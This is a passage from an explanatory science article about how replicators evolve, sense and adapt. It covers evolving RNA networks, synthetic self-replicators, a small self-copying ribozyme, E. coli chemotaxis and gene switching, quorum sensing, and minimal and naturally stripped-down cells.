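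In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi extended the experiment from 120 rounds to 240, or 1,200 hours of copying. By then the single starting RNA had produced five lasting lineages, three of hosts and two of parasites. Their shares of the population swung widely until about round 190 and then became fairly stable. Two more runs, started with RNA from an early stage of the first, diversified similarly but through different mutations.

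The team tested which replicases copied which RNAs from round 228:

| RNA | Main source of its replicase |
|---|---|
| Host 1 | Itself and host 2 |
| Host 2 | Itself |
| Host 3 | Mostly host 2 |
| Specialist parasite | Host 2 only |
| Generalist parasite | All three hosts, about equally |

Host 2's replicase copied all five RNAs. Mizuuchi and colleagues call host 2 cooperative, but it copies other RNAs because its replicase accepts a wide range of them, not because it chooses partners.

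Simulations suggested that the lineages also helped each other survive indirectly. Without the specialist parasite to limit it, for example, host 2 tended to drive out host 1. The team could confirm only one of these predictions in the laboratory, that the specialist parasite disappears without host 2. When they restarted the experiment with isolated copies of all five RNAs, host 3 soon disappeared as well. They suspect it had depended on another RNA they had not isolated.

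These experiments support Ray's argument that other replicators create surroundings worth adapting to. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* also supports it with simulations in which networks with one parasite survived under a wider range of conditions than networks of hosts alone. But the hosts' resistance is a fixed trait. A resistant replicase copies parasites poorly whether or not any are nearby, and no one has reported a host that makes a different replicase when parasites are common.

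### What droplets change

In an open tube, replicase drifts away from the RNA that encodes it and copies any suitable RNA it meets, including parasites that don't encode replicase. The replicase gene therefore gives its carrier no advantage, and a parasite one-ninth as long as its host is copied much faster.

A droplet keeps the replicase close to the RNA that encodes it, so parasites in a droplet without a host soon run out of replicase. If parasites are scattered at random with an average of one per droplet, e^(−1) or about 37% of droplets contain none. With an average of three, only about 5% contain none. Hosts copy themselves freely in the parasite-free droplets, and the stirring then spreads them to other droplets.

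Droplets can also give longer molecules an advantage. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, studied two kinds of RNA, one encoding a copying enzyme and the other a metabolic enzyme. When a droplet splits, one half may receive only one kind and so lack an essential gene. A single RNA with both genes takes longer to copy but avoids this risk. Theorists had predicted that such joined molecules could evolve in compartments, and they did in this experiment, whereas selection in Spiegelman's tube would have removed the extra gene.

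*Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* describes DNA that encodes its own copying enzymes inside liposomes, tiny bubbles with a fatty membrane. The DNA gained beneficial mutations within ten rounds, although the researchers still supplied the protein-making machinery.

### Synthetic replicators that make their own building blocks

Sijbren Otto's group in the Netherlands builds replicators that do not come from any organism. van Esterik, Marchetti and Otto (2026), in *Building Molecules by a Self‐Replicator That Catalyzes Acyl Hydrazone Formation*, describe how one of them copies itself:

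1. The building block is a small molecule with two sulfur groups and a short chain of five amino acids. In air, the sulfur groups link up, and the building blocks form rings of different sizes.
2. Rings of six stack into fibres. The remaining rings keep exchanging parts, which replaces the six-membered rings that the fibres have taken up.
3. Stirring breaks the fibres. Each break creates new ends where rings can attach, so growth becomes exponential.

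The fibres also speed up several other reactions, some of which help them copy. In one, they split another compound, releasing a product that helps the sulfur groups link up. Otto told Chemistry World that this was a chance discovery of something "that was never designed in".

*Darwinian Evolution Emerges in Synthetic Chemical Systems* describes the group's later experiments, in which selection acted on a side effect of this kind. The fibres bind a dye, thioflavin T, which in light produces a reactive form of oxygen. This oxygen links the sulfur groups of loose building blocks, turning them into the material from which new rings form. Fibres that bind and activate the dye better produce this material faster.

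In *Selection for Photocatalytic Function through Darwinian Evolution of Synthetic Self-Replicators* (2024), competing replicators shared a reactor with a constant inflow of building blocks and a constant outflow of the mixture. Replicators that copied too slowly were washed out. Those best at driving the light reaction outcompeted the others, both when rings of three competed with rings of six and when variants of the six-membered ring competed with each other.

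Producing this material is therefore a functional sub-goal. The researchers chose the dye, the light and the building blocks, but they did not select fibres by hand for making more material. Selection for making more material probably works only if a fibre keeps a good share of what it makes, as a host in a droplet keeps its replicase. That is plausible, because van Esterik and colleagues describe reservoirs of rings on the fibres' surfaces.

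The trait is still fixed. Otto's group also found, in *Light-driven eco-evolutionary dynamics in a synthetic replicator system* (2023), that the brightness of the light determined which of two replicators became dominant. Only the mix of replicators changed, as with programs in a crowded memory. *Light‐Driven Competitive Selection in a Protein‐Catalyzed Dissipative Peptide Replication* also reports selection between types that depends on the energy supply.

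These replicators can also vary in few ways. According to *A synthetic replicator system undergoing Darwinian-like evolution*, ring size was the only inherited difference in the brightness experiments. An RNA of just 45 nucleotides has about 10^27 possible sequences.

### RNA enzymes that copy RNA

The simplest RNA replicator would be a ribozyme (an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme) that could copy itself without protein. Earlier RNA-copying ribozymes were roughly 150 to 300 nucleotides long and could copy other RNAs but not themselves. One of these ribozymes copied RNA exponentially in Attwater, Augustin and colleagues' *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication* (2025).

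Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge, which did that work, has since found a much smaller ribozyme, QT45, which is 45 nucleotides long. The group searched about 12 trillion random sequences and improved the best candidates through 18 rounds of selection (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026, *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*).

RNA copying takes two stages. The ribozyme first has to make its complementary strand, a kind of negative, and then use that as a template for a new ribozyme. QT45 can do both, but only with considerable help:

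- The nucleotides come in ready-made groups of three, which carry the chemical energy needed to join them.
- The reactions take place in slightly alkaline ice at −7°C.
- Each new strand grows from a short starter piece that the researchers supply.
- To make a copy of itself, QT45 also needs one ready-made piece of six nucleotides.
- The two stages run in separate tubes, so QT45 has not yet completed a full cycle of self-copying.

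After 72 days, the yield was about 0.2% in each stage. Under the group's standard conditions, QT45 has a half-life of about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would break down in that time. QT45 therefore breaks down much faster than it copies itself.

The error threshold is another obstacle. QT45 made its complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy per nucleotide. Gianni and colleagues calculated that, at this accuracy, working ribozymes would make up less than 0.5% of the population. At 97.4%, which a larger ribozyme has reached, they would make up about 12%.

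Von Neumann's machine kept its working parts separate from its description, but a QT45 molecule has to serve as both. It must fold up to work as an enzyme and unfold to act as a template. It also tends to stick to its complementary strand, which stops both strands from working. The six-nucleotide piece helps by occupying part of the template.

*Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* (Radakovic, Todisco and colleagues, 2025) describes a different ribozyme that can already sustain itself through repeated dilution by promoting its own assembly from supplied fragments. But its capacity to evolve is probably limited, because large fragments allow fewer new sequences than single nucleotides or groups of three do.

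### No evolved response to a cue

None of these molecular replicators has evolved to respond to a cue in a way that helps it leave more copies. The 2025 and 2026 experiments showed progress in copying, catalysis and selection between types, but no such response.

Such a response had little chance to evolve in these experiments, because the fresh mixture was usually the same from one transfer to the next and a sensor would have brought no benefit. A better test would switch unpredictably between mixtures with and without an inhibitor, then compare identical copies of the surviving RNA in both.

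A sensor also needs room in the RNA's sequence. QT45 has little to spare, since Gianni and colleagues found that most single changes made it work less well and that most of its core could not tolerate deletions. The host RNAs of Ichihashi's group are probably better candidates. They are more than 40 times as long and encode a protein, and in droplets they can keep genes that aren't involved in copying.

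## How do living cells sense and adapt?

Unlike the self-copying molecules studied so far, bacteria respond to many cues in ways that help them leave more copies. The best understood of these responses is chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims towards sugars and amino acids using a memory that lasts a few seconds.

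### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating long threads called flagella. When their motors turn counterclockwise, the cell moves forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and ends up facing a roughly random direction. A run typically lasts about a second.

The cell compares concentrations over time because it is too small to compare the food at its two ends. Collisions with water molecules turn it around before it could get a reliable reading, as Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*. If the concentration of an attractant (a chemical that the cell swims towards) rises during a run, the next tumble tends to come later. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the food without choosing a direction.

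The signal travels from the food to the motors in four steps:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors, which are proteins that span the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five types, according to *Networked Chemoreceptors Benefit Bacterial Chemotaxis Performance*.
2. The receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA normally attaches phosphate groups to a smaller protein, CheY. When CheA is less active, less CheY carries phosphate.
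4. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. With less of it, the cell keeps running.

Another enzyme, CheZ, constantly removes phosphate from CheY, so old signals fade quickly.

The receptors form a lattice with CheA and the connecting protein CheW. Hathcock, Zheng and Tu (2026) model this lattice in *A structure-based model of the bacterial chemosensory array*. Neighbouring units influence each other, so a small change in the number of occupied receptors can change the activity of many CheA molecules. Adding CheW strengthens these links and lets a normal cell respond to lower concentrations.

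All this takes thousands of protein molecules. One laboratory strain has 4,500 copies of CheA (*Number of copies of the kinase CheA*) and 6,700 of CheW (*Number of receptor-kinase couplers (CheW)*) per cell, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements.

In most related signalling systems, the enzyme that starts the signal is also the sensor. Chemotaxis is unusual because separate receptors control its starting enzyme, CheA, as *Chemotaxis and Related Signaling Systems in Vibrio cholerae* explains. This probably makes it easier to evolve responses to new chemicals, because a new receptor only has to connect to CheA to use the existing route to the motors.

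### How the cell resets its sensitivity

When a cell swims into a region with twice as much attractant, spread evenly, CheA becomes less active within about a twentieth of a second, and the cell tumbles less. CheA then returns to its earlier activity over roughly ten seconds. Biologists call this return "adaptation", but "resetting" avoids confusion with evolved adaptation. Without resetting, the cell would keep running even though conditions had stopped improving, and it would be less able to respond to another increase.

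Two enzymes do the resetting. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and CheB removes them. Barkai and Leibler (1997) proposed in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* that CheR works at a constant rate, while CheB acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version of their model, only receptors with methyl groups can be active, and the amount of methylated receptor, M, changes as

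dM/dt = V_R − V_B × A / (K + A)

Here A is the total activity, V_R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, V_B is the maximum rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB removes them at half that rate. V_B must exceed V_R.

M stops changing when the two rates are equal, so V_R × (K + A) = V_B × A. Solving for A gives the steady activity:

A* = K × V_R / (V_B − V_R)

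The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so activity returns to the same level whatever the background.

For example, if V_R is 1, V_B is 3 and K is 1, then A* is 0.5. If extra attractant reduces A to 0.3, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of 0.69 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Methylation rises, which raises activity back to 0.5. If the attractant then disappears and A jumps to 0.8, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of 1.33, and activity falls back to 0.5.

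The methyl groups also serve as the memory. Activity equals M times the share of methylated receptors that are active, and attractant lowers that share. If more attractant halves the share from 1/2 to 1/4, M has to double from 1 to 2 to bring activity back to 0.5. M therefore reflects the concentration over the last few seconds. Receptors respond to the present concentration much faster than M changes, so a difference between A and A* indicates that conditions have recently improved or worsened.

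Engineers call this integral feedback. Close to the steady level, the equation is approximately dM/dt = k × (A* − A), where k is a constant, so M adds up past differences between A* and A. A car's cruise control can work the same way, by opening the throttle further while the car is below the set speed. On a hill, the throttle settles at a new position and the speed returns to its set value. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model has integral feedback. They argued that some form of it is necessary for resetting to stay exact when the amounts of protein vary.

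Those amounts do vary, partly because some of the proteins are scarce. Barkai and Leibler considered cells with only 100 to 300 copies of CheR. When they randomly doubled or halved every rate and protein amount in their full model, more than 80% of the altered versions still came within about 15% of exact resetting. In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in real bacteria. Changing the protein amounts altered the steady activity and the resetting time, but resetting remained just as precise. The formula for A* predicts this, because changing V_R changes the steady level but does not make it depend on the attractant. A mutation that changes how much of these proteins a cell makes is therefore unlikely to ruin its ability to reset.

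Chemotaxis clearly meets the test for step 3 of the four steps of adaptation, a response to a cue within a lifetime, because genetically identical cells behave differently in rising and falling concentrations. It does not meet the test for step 4, learning from experience, because experience does not change how a cell responds to the cue. The cue is the change in concentration, and a rise always delays tumbling. Cells use a short memory to detect this change, so one that reaches a certain concentration from below keeps running, while one that reaches the same concentration from above soon tumbles.

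### How much information reaches the cell

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much information about changing attractant concentrations reaches CheA in *E. coli* (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, 2021). They exposed immobilised cells to small, sudden changes in concentration, used fluorescent labels to follow CheA's activity, and tracked other cells as they swam. In a gradient of steepness g per millimetre, CheA receives about 0.22 × g² bits per second.

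In a gradient where the concentration rises 2.7-fold over 5 mm, g is 0.2, and the cell gets about 0.009 bits per second, or one bit every two minutes. It would need about one bit per run, roughly a hundred times as much, to determine before each tumble whether conditions were improving. The cell nevertheless drifts towards the attractant at about 0.9 micrometres per second, because slight biases add up over thousands of runs. At that speed it would take about an hour and a half to cover the 5 mm.

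Mattingly and colleagues also derived the maximum speed at which a cell can climb a gradient, given the rate at which it receives information. Real cells reached about 66% of that speed. The maximum speed rises with the square root of the information rate, so a cell needs four times the information rate to double its maximum speed.

In experiments reported in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) compared the information in the arrival of molecules at the cell's surface with the information in CheA's activity. In shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at most about 1.4% of what was available, and about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered. Noise inside the cell accounts for most of the loss, though physicists had long thought that chance variation in the arrivals limited the cell's sensing. Simulated cells that could use all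 the available information climbed gradients much faster.

In another 2026 paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres argues that this loss need not make *E. coli* bad at chemotaxis. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out on average. With or without noise, the cell in his model drifts at an average speed of v × α × g / 2, where v is its swimming speed and α is the strength of its response. By contrast, an amoeba estimates the direction of a gradient across its body and moves that way, so noise can send it in the wrong direction.

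These findings may be compatible. Endres's formula takes the strength of the response as given, but noise may limit how strong a response can usefully be. A cell that reacted more strongly to changes in food would also react more strongly to its own noise. With less noise, cells could evolve a stronger response and climb towards food faster.

Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why *E. coli* has not evolved a better sensor. The resources needed for more accurate sensing may slow growth more than the extra accuracy speeds it up, and the lattice that amplifies weak signals probably adds noise too. Laboratory strains have also evolved in steep gradients, where a crude sensor may be good enough.

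### Switching genes on for a sugar

Chemotaxis uses proteins that the cell already has, but *E. coli* can also respond by making new ones. For example, it makes large amounts of the proteins for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when they are useful.

When there is no lactose, a protein called the lac repressor sits on the DNA near the start of the lactose genes and keeps the cell from reading them. It does not block them completely, so the cell always has a few copies of a transporter that brings in lactose and an enzyme that splits it. When lactose appears, the transporter brings some in, and the enzyme turns part of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA, and the cell makes many more copies of both proteins. If glucose is also available, the lactose genes stay mostly off and the cell uses the glucose first.

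This sensor needs far fewer molecules than chemotaxis does. EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell* gives 8 to 12 lac repressors per cell, each made of four identical parts. A few are enough because they only have to block particular sites on the DNA.

Some mutants have no working repressor, so they make the lactose proteins all the time. They do well if lactose is always present, but waste material and energy when it is absent. Normal cells avoid this waste by responding to lactose, which fits the theory that sensing is more useful than a fixed trait when surroundings vary.

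*Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* groups gene switching with mutation as long-term adaptation, in contrast to rapid changes in existing proteins. But gene switching doesn't alter the DNA sequence, and it reverses when the lactose runs out. Daughter cells inherit leftover lactose proteins, but once production stops, each division halves the amount per cell, leaving about 3% after five divisions. A mutation stays in the lineage unless another mutation reverses it or the lineage dies out.

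| Process | What changes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an attractant | The activity of CheA | 0.05 seconds |
| Resetting | Methyl groups on the receptors | 7 to 10 seconds |
| Gene switching | The proteins that the cell makes | Minutes to hours |
| Natural selection | The mix of inherited variants | Many generations |

Gene switching is slow because the cell has to build the proteins. *Probing chemotaxis activity in Escherichia coli using fluorescent protein fusions* notes that tests based on newly made proteins usually take between 30 minutes and a few hours to give a clear signal. Selection is slower. Even in bacteria dividing every 20 minutes, a mutation that raises copying by a tenth would take about two days to spread from one cell in a million to half the population.

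### Detecting other cells

Many bacteria also respond to how crowded they are, a response biologists call quorum sensing. Each cell releases a small signal molecule. The signal drifts away or breaks down when there are few cells, but when there are many, it builds up, binds to proteins inside the cells and switches genes on or off.

If N is the number of cells in a given volume, k is the rate at which each cell releases the signal, and d is the fraction of the signal that disappears per unit of time, the concentration settles at

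S = k × N / d

The genes switch on when the level of the signal, S, passes a threshold. In *Aliivibrio fischeri*, a marine bacterium that lives in the light organs of certain squid, these genes make the cell produce light. The signal also increases its own production, which makes the switch sharper. A single cell in open water would glow too faintly to matter, but a dense population in a squid produces visible light, and the squid supplies the bacteria with nutrients.

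Quorum sensing also lets cells respond within their lifetime. If an experimenter dilutes a glowing population, the same cells and their offspring gradually stop glowing. By contrast, the Tierra hosts' resistance to parasites was a fixed trait, as far as anyone has shown.

Cells detect crowding only indirectly, through the concentration of the signal. If flowing water removes the signal twice as fast, it takes twice as many cells to reach the threshold. A single cell in a droplet of a trillionth of a litre has the same density as a billion cells per millilitre, so its own signal could build up as if it were in a crowd.

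### Proxies for reproduction

CheA's activity reflects recent changes in the concentrations of certain chemicals, the lac repressor responds to allolactose, and quorum sensing responds to a signal molecule. Nothing in these systems represents reproduction. *E. coli* also has machinery that copies its DNA and divides the cell, but nothing in the cell tracks how many descendants it has, so it is still a blind replicator.

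Cells rely on proxies for fitness, which are things they can detect that usually went along with leaving more copies in their ancestors' surroundings. Measuring reproduction directly would be of little use for steering, because an *E. coli* cell takes at least 20 minutes or so to divide and makes about a thousand runs in that time. The division would not show which of those runs went in the right direction, whereas the cell can detect a change in aspartate, an amino acid it uses as food, within a single run.

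The chemicals a cell follows can be poor proxies for food. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler published experiments showing that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores others it uses readily. The cells also followed attractants even when surrounded by food. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews this work. Adler also found mutants that could still digest certain attractants but no longer swam towards them, so the ability to use a food does not guarantee the ability to find it.

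In the 2021 experiments by Mattingly and colleagues, the cells moved towards α-methyl-aspartate, an attractant that binds to the same receptor as aspartate but does not feed them. Similarly, the artificial compound IPTG acts on the lac repressor to switch on the lactose genes, although *E. coli* cannot digest it.

These mistakes do little harm in nature as long as decoys are rare. If α-methyl-aspartate were common and aspartate scarce, selection would favour variants that ignored it. But an individual cell would keep making the same mistake, because its chemotaxis system does not detect whether the chemical turned out to be food.

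### Steering by metabolism

The cell's metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep it alive and growing, could provide such a check. Egbert and colleagues simulated a bacterium with no receptors and no separate signalling pathway. Its metabolism is a single process in which a catalyst uses material and energy from the surroundings to make more of itself, while the existing catalyst gradually breaks down.

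The catalyst also controls movement, because the chance of tumbling is proportional to its concentration. A poorly fed cell has little catalyst, so it runs and explores, while a well-fed cell has plenty and tumbles more or less on the spot. The simulated bacteria therefore tend to stay where their metabolism is doing well, without detecting food directly. A chemical that does not feed the metabolism would not hold them in place, even if it closely resembled food.

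This suggests that a blind replicator might begin to sense through its metabolism, which already contains substances whose concentrations change with its food supply. If the replicator can also move, a mutation only has to make one of those substances affect its movement. The simulated cells stop where food is plentiful but do not compare present and past concentrations. Egbert and colleagues cite simulations by Goldstein and Soyer in which this simpler strategy evolved quite easily, while true gradient-climbing evolved only under special conditions. *E. coli* sometimes uses the simpler strategy too, when researchers remove parts of its normal chemotaxis pathway.

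Metabolic steering can also let a cell respond immediately to a new food, without evolving a separate receptor for it. In *Behavioral metabolution*, the same researchers found that a simulated bacterium tended to stay near an unfamiliar compound if the compound activated a new reaction that produced more catalyst.

Evidence from real bacteria partly supports these models. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* does not swim towards indigestible imitations of its foods. If researchers block its ability to digest one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant but still responds to others. The better a chemical supports growth, the more strongly it attracts the cells. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen in its metabolism. Later researchers found that it also swims towards glycerol, a food that Adler had reported it ignored.

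Most of this evidence shows that metabolism influences behaviour, but not that behaviour can occur without sensors. In *E. coli*, changes in energy production generally act on CheA, so they use the same pathway as other attractants. *E. coli* also has a dedicated sensor for the state of its own metabolism, the receptor Aer, which responds to the cell's energy supply. Aer and two other minor receptors together number only about 1,000 copies per cell, according to BioNumbers' *Number of minor receptors (Trg+Tap+Aer)*. A sensor like Aer might have replaced an earlier, direct link between metabolism and movement, but studying living bacteria cannot establish whether it did.

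The researchers also built into the models both the ability to move and a helpful link between movement and metabolism, so the simulations show that such a link would work but not how likely it is to arise. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) go further in *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, proposing that the precursors of life already regulated their surroundings in response to their own condition. Barandiaran and Moreno, however, argue in *Adaptivity* that adaptive behaviour requires not just metabolism but also a regulatory system that can operate partly independently of it.

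A later model gives one reason for such independence. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) compared simulated cells that could die of starvation or burst from growing too much. Some responded only to the amount of food around them, some to the amount of a metabolic product inside them, and others to whether that product was increasing or decreasing. Each rule failed in some conditions that a cell could have survived. For example, a badly depleted cell can die at a food level that would keep a healthy one alive, so always seeking the same level may not save it.

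Cells that could switch between responding to food and responding to changes in their metabolism survived in more conditions than any others. *E. coli* also appears to use both kinds of information. Its receptors detect promising chemicals within a fraction of a second, while its metabolism responds only to those it can use.

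## What does a cell keep when it is stripped down to copying itself?

*E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and many of them help only in certain conditions. A bacterium that always lived in the same nutrient-rich environment could survive without those genes. Researchers have built such a bacterium by removing genes from a simpler species, and some parasites and symbionts have lost most of their genes naturally. These cells are closer than *E. coli* to a system whose only drive is to copy itself, and the genes they keep give some idea of how much of a cell copying requires.

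### Building a minimal cell

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a goat parasite with an already small genome. In 2010 the team had built a near-exact copy of this genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, where it took control of the cell. The resulting strain, JCVI-syn1.0, has 901 genes.

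The team's first minimal design relied mostly on what biologists already knew about essential genes. The team divided it into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments were unchanged. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

They then tested the genes directly by inserting a short piece of DNA at random places in the genome, which usually disables the gene it lands in. They recorded where the insertions were in about 80,000 colonies, let the cells multiply together for more than 40 generations, and checked again:

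- 240 genes had essentially no insertions, so the cell could not live without them.
- 229 genes had insertions that disappeared as the cells multiplied. The cell could live without these "quasi-essential" genes but grew more slowly.
- 432 genes had insertions that persisted, so they appeared to be non-essential.

A new design left out about 90% of the non-essential genes. This time all eight segments worked separately, but a cell with all eight died because the design had removed genes that back each other up. If two genes do the same essential job, losing either one does no harm, so the test classes both as non-essential, but losing both is fatal.

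Hutchison and colleagues restored some genes and removed others to produce JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes and 531,000 base pairs (the letters of double-stranded DNA). It doubles about every three hours, compared with every hour for syn1.0. An earlier version with about 40 more genes doubled every 92 minutes, so the minimal cell is a compromise between few genes and a workable growth rate.

Selection repaired one of the team's mistakes. In one segment, they had accidentally deleted the signal that starts the reading of an essential gene. The cells hardly grew for six days, but faster-growing patches appeared over the next six. Some cells from these patches had mutations that weakened a stop signal in front of the gene, and another had one that created a new start signal.

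### What the remaining genes do

Hutchison and colleagues sorted the 473 genes by function.

| Function | Genes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading genes and making proteins | 195 | 41% |
| Copying and preserving the genome | 34 | 7% |
| Building and running the membrane | 84 | 18% |
| Processing food and materials inside the cell | 81 | 17% |
| Not assigned | 79 | 17% |

Von Neumann's copier, B, corresponds to the 34 genes in the second row, and his constructor, A, needs most of the 195 genes in the first. Tierra supplies the constructor to its programs, which helps explain why an 80-instruction program can copy itself while a cell needs hundreds of genes.

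Only 9 of the 473 genes are classified as regulation, and the team had deleted another 10 in that category. The category is broad, so some of the nine may not detect anything outside the cell. The cell also kept all 15 genes for taking up and breaking down glucose, but only 2 of 36 for other sources of carbon. With one main food, it has little use for a switch like the one *E. coli* uses for lactose.

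The count of nine may be too low, because 149 of the genes had no known specific function in 2016. A later analysis, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, estimated that about 15% of the proteins were unexplained and used computation to predict what a quarter of them do. Some resemble parts of bacterial defences against viruses. Such defences often switch on when a virus attacks, so the minimal cell may be able to respond to more than its regulation genes suggest.

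### What the growth medium does for the cell

JCVI-syn3.0 lives in a broth that provides glucose and almost all the amino acids, lipids, nucleotides and vitamins it needs. It makes few of these itself and relies on transport proteins in its membrane to bring them in. Hutchison and colleagues point out that the size of a minimal genome depends on the environment, and expect a cell in harsher conditions to need more genes.

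The method was also likely to make sensors look dispensable, because the team chose which genes to keep by whether they mattered for growth in this broth at a steady temperature. A gene that helped a cell survive a food shortage would have looked non-essential, because the test included no shortage. JCVI-syn3.0 therefore shows that a cell can copy itself with very little regulation when people feed it and keep its temperature steady, but not how much regulation a cell needs in the wild.

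The cell's copying depends on its surroundings even without a dedicated sensor. In 2025 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the complete cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger relative, in space and time. In their model, DNA copying slows when metabolism supplies fewer nucleotides, so identical cells would behave differently in rich and poor surroundings. That difference could simply result from the shortage. It is an adaptive response only if slowing down helps the cell leave more copies.

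### Two thousand generations of evolution

In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues tested whether such a bare cell could still evolve. They used JCVI-syn3B, a version with 19 genes restored to make it easier to grow, and kept four populations of it and four of syn1.0 for 300 days. Each day they moved 1% of every population into fresh broth, where it had to grow about 101-fold to recover its numbers. That is log₂ 101, or 6.66, doublings a day, or about 2,000 generations in all.

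They measured fitness by growing each strain for a day alongside a fluorescent version of syn1.0:

W = ln(N₁ / N₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of the tested strain at the start and end of the day, and R₀ and R₁ are those of the fluorescent strain. The team rescaled the results so that the original syn1.0 scored 1. The minimal cell started at about 0.47, because removing genes had reduced its fitness by 53%. After 2,000 generations it averaged 0.998, which put it level with the original syn1.0, although syn1.0's own descendants had also improved by then.

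The minimal cell had a large supply of mutations. It makes about 3.25 errors per 100 million nucleotides copied, and both strains have the highest mutation rates recorded in a cellular organism. The team estimated that every nucleotide in the genome mutated more than 250 times in each population during the experiment.

But copying is still accurate enough that roughly 98% of copies are perfect, with an average of about 0.017 errors across the genome's 531,000 base pairs. If the intact sequence copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants, Eigen's formula gives a maximum length of about 71 million nucleotides at this error rate. With an advantage of only 10%, the limit is about 2.9 million, more than five times the length of the minimal genome. Copying errors would therefore not prevent this cell from keeping a gene for a useful sensor.

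Moger-Reischer and colleagues identified 14 genes in which mutations had probably helped the minimal cell. One was *ftsZ*, whose protein helps a cell pinch in two when it divides. Several populations had evolved a shortened version of this protein. When the team put one such mutation into the original strains, it raised the minimal cell's fitness by 14% and syn1.0's by 25%.

The researchers had expected changes in transport genes to be especially important, since the minimal cell imports so much, but these were no more common than in syn1.0. Changes in genes for making membrane lipids seemed to matter more. About a quarter of the genes under selection encode proteins of unknown function. As they evolved, syn1.0 cells nearly doubled in diameter, while the minimal cells stayed about the same size.

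The populations grew better, which is step 1, copying faster. The team reported no new response to a cue, but the experiment was not designed to find one, because they measured growth, competition, DNA changes and cell size, and gave the cells the same broth every day. A cell that prepared for the end of each day's food might have had an advantage, but the team would have needed a separate test to detect this.

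### Making the minimal cell swim

JCVI-syn3B cannot move by itself. Kiyama, Kakizawa and colleagues gave it genes from *Spiroplasma*, a distant relative shaped like a corkscrew (*Reconstitution of a minimal motility system based on Spiroplasma swimming*, 2022). *Spiroplasma* swims by switching its coil back and forth between left-handed and right-handed. The boundary between the two coils travels along the body, which rotates and pushes water backwards.

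The researchers added genes for the six proteins in the ribbon that drives this movement, and the minimal cell began to swim in a similar way. Two related proteins are enough to produce the force, according to the review *Cooperative and divergent properties of bacterial actin isoforms in Spiroplasma swimming*. *Live imaging of bacterial actin MreBs from Spiroplasma causing helicity switching* suggests that they produce it in the minimal cell when one protein makes filaments of the other change shape.

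Kiyama and colleagues say that each of the six proteins evolved from either an enzyme or MreB, a protein that helps many bacteria keep their shape. A motor can therefore evolve from parts that originally did something else. However, the experiment does not show how likely the minimal cell is to evolve a motor of its own, because researchers gave it finished genes from a species that could already swim.

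None of the six added proteins is a receptor, so they let the cell move but not control when it turns. Swimming would mostly waste energy in uniform broth, but it could become useful in patchy surroundings if a mutation linked the motor to the cell's metabolism, as in the simulated bacteria that stay where they are well fed. A swimming minimal cell would be a good test of whether such a link can evolve.

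### A natural cell devoted to copying itself

In 2025, Harada, Nishimura and colleagues described a microbe that had lost even more than the laboratory cell, in *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (final version published October 2026). While sequencing the DNA associated with a single plankton cell from the sea off Japan, they found a circular genome of only 238,000 base pairs. It belongs to an archaeon, one of a group of single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. They named it *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, after a tiny Shinto deity.

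*Sukunaarchaeum* has 189 genes, according to *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes que desafía los límites* (Europa Press, 2026). More than half of its genome encodes what it needs to copy itself, including the machinery for making proteins, according to *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The microbe has lost nearly all recognisable genes for producing energy or making nutrients, so it must get both from another cell. Unlike a virus, it still has genes for its own ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins.

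Some of the microbe's genome serves functions other than copying. *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that about a quarter of it encodes large proteins that probably sit in the cell membrane. Similar proteins help the only other known parasitic archaeon invade its host. A cell that takes all its food from another cell has to find that cell and hold on to it in order to copy itself.

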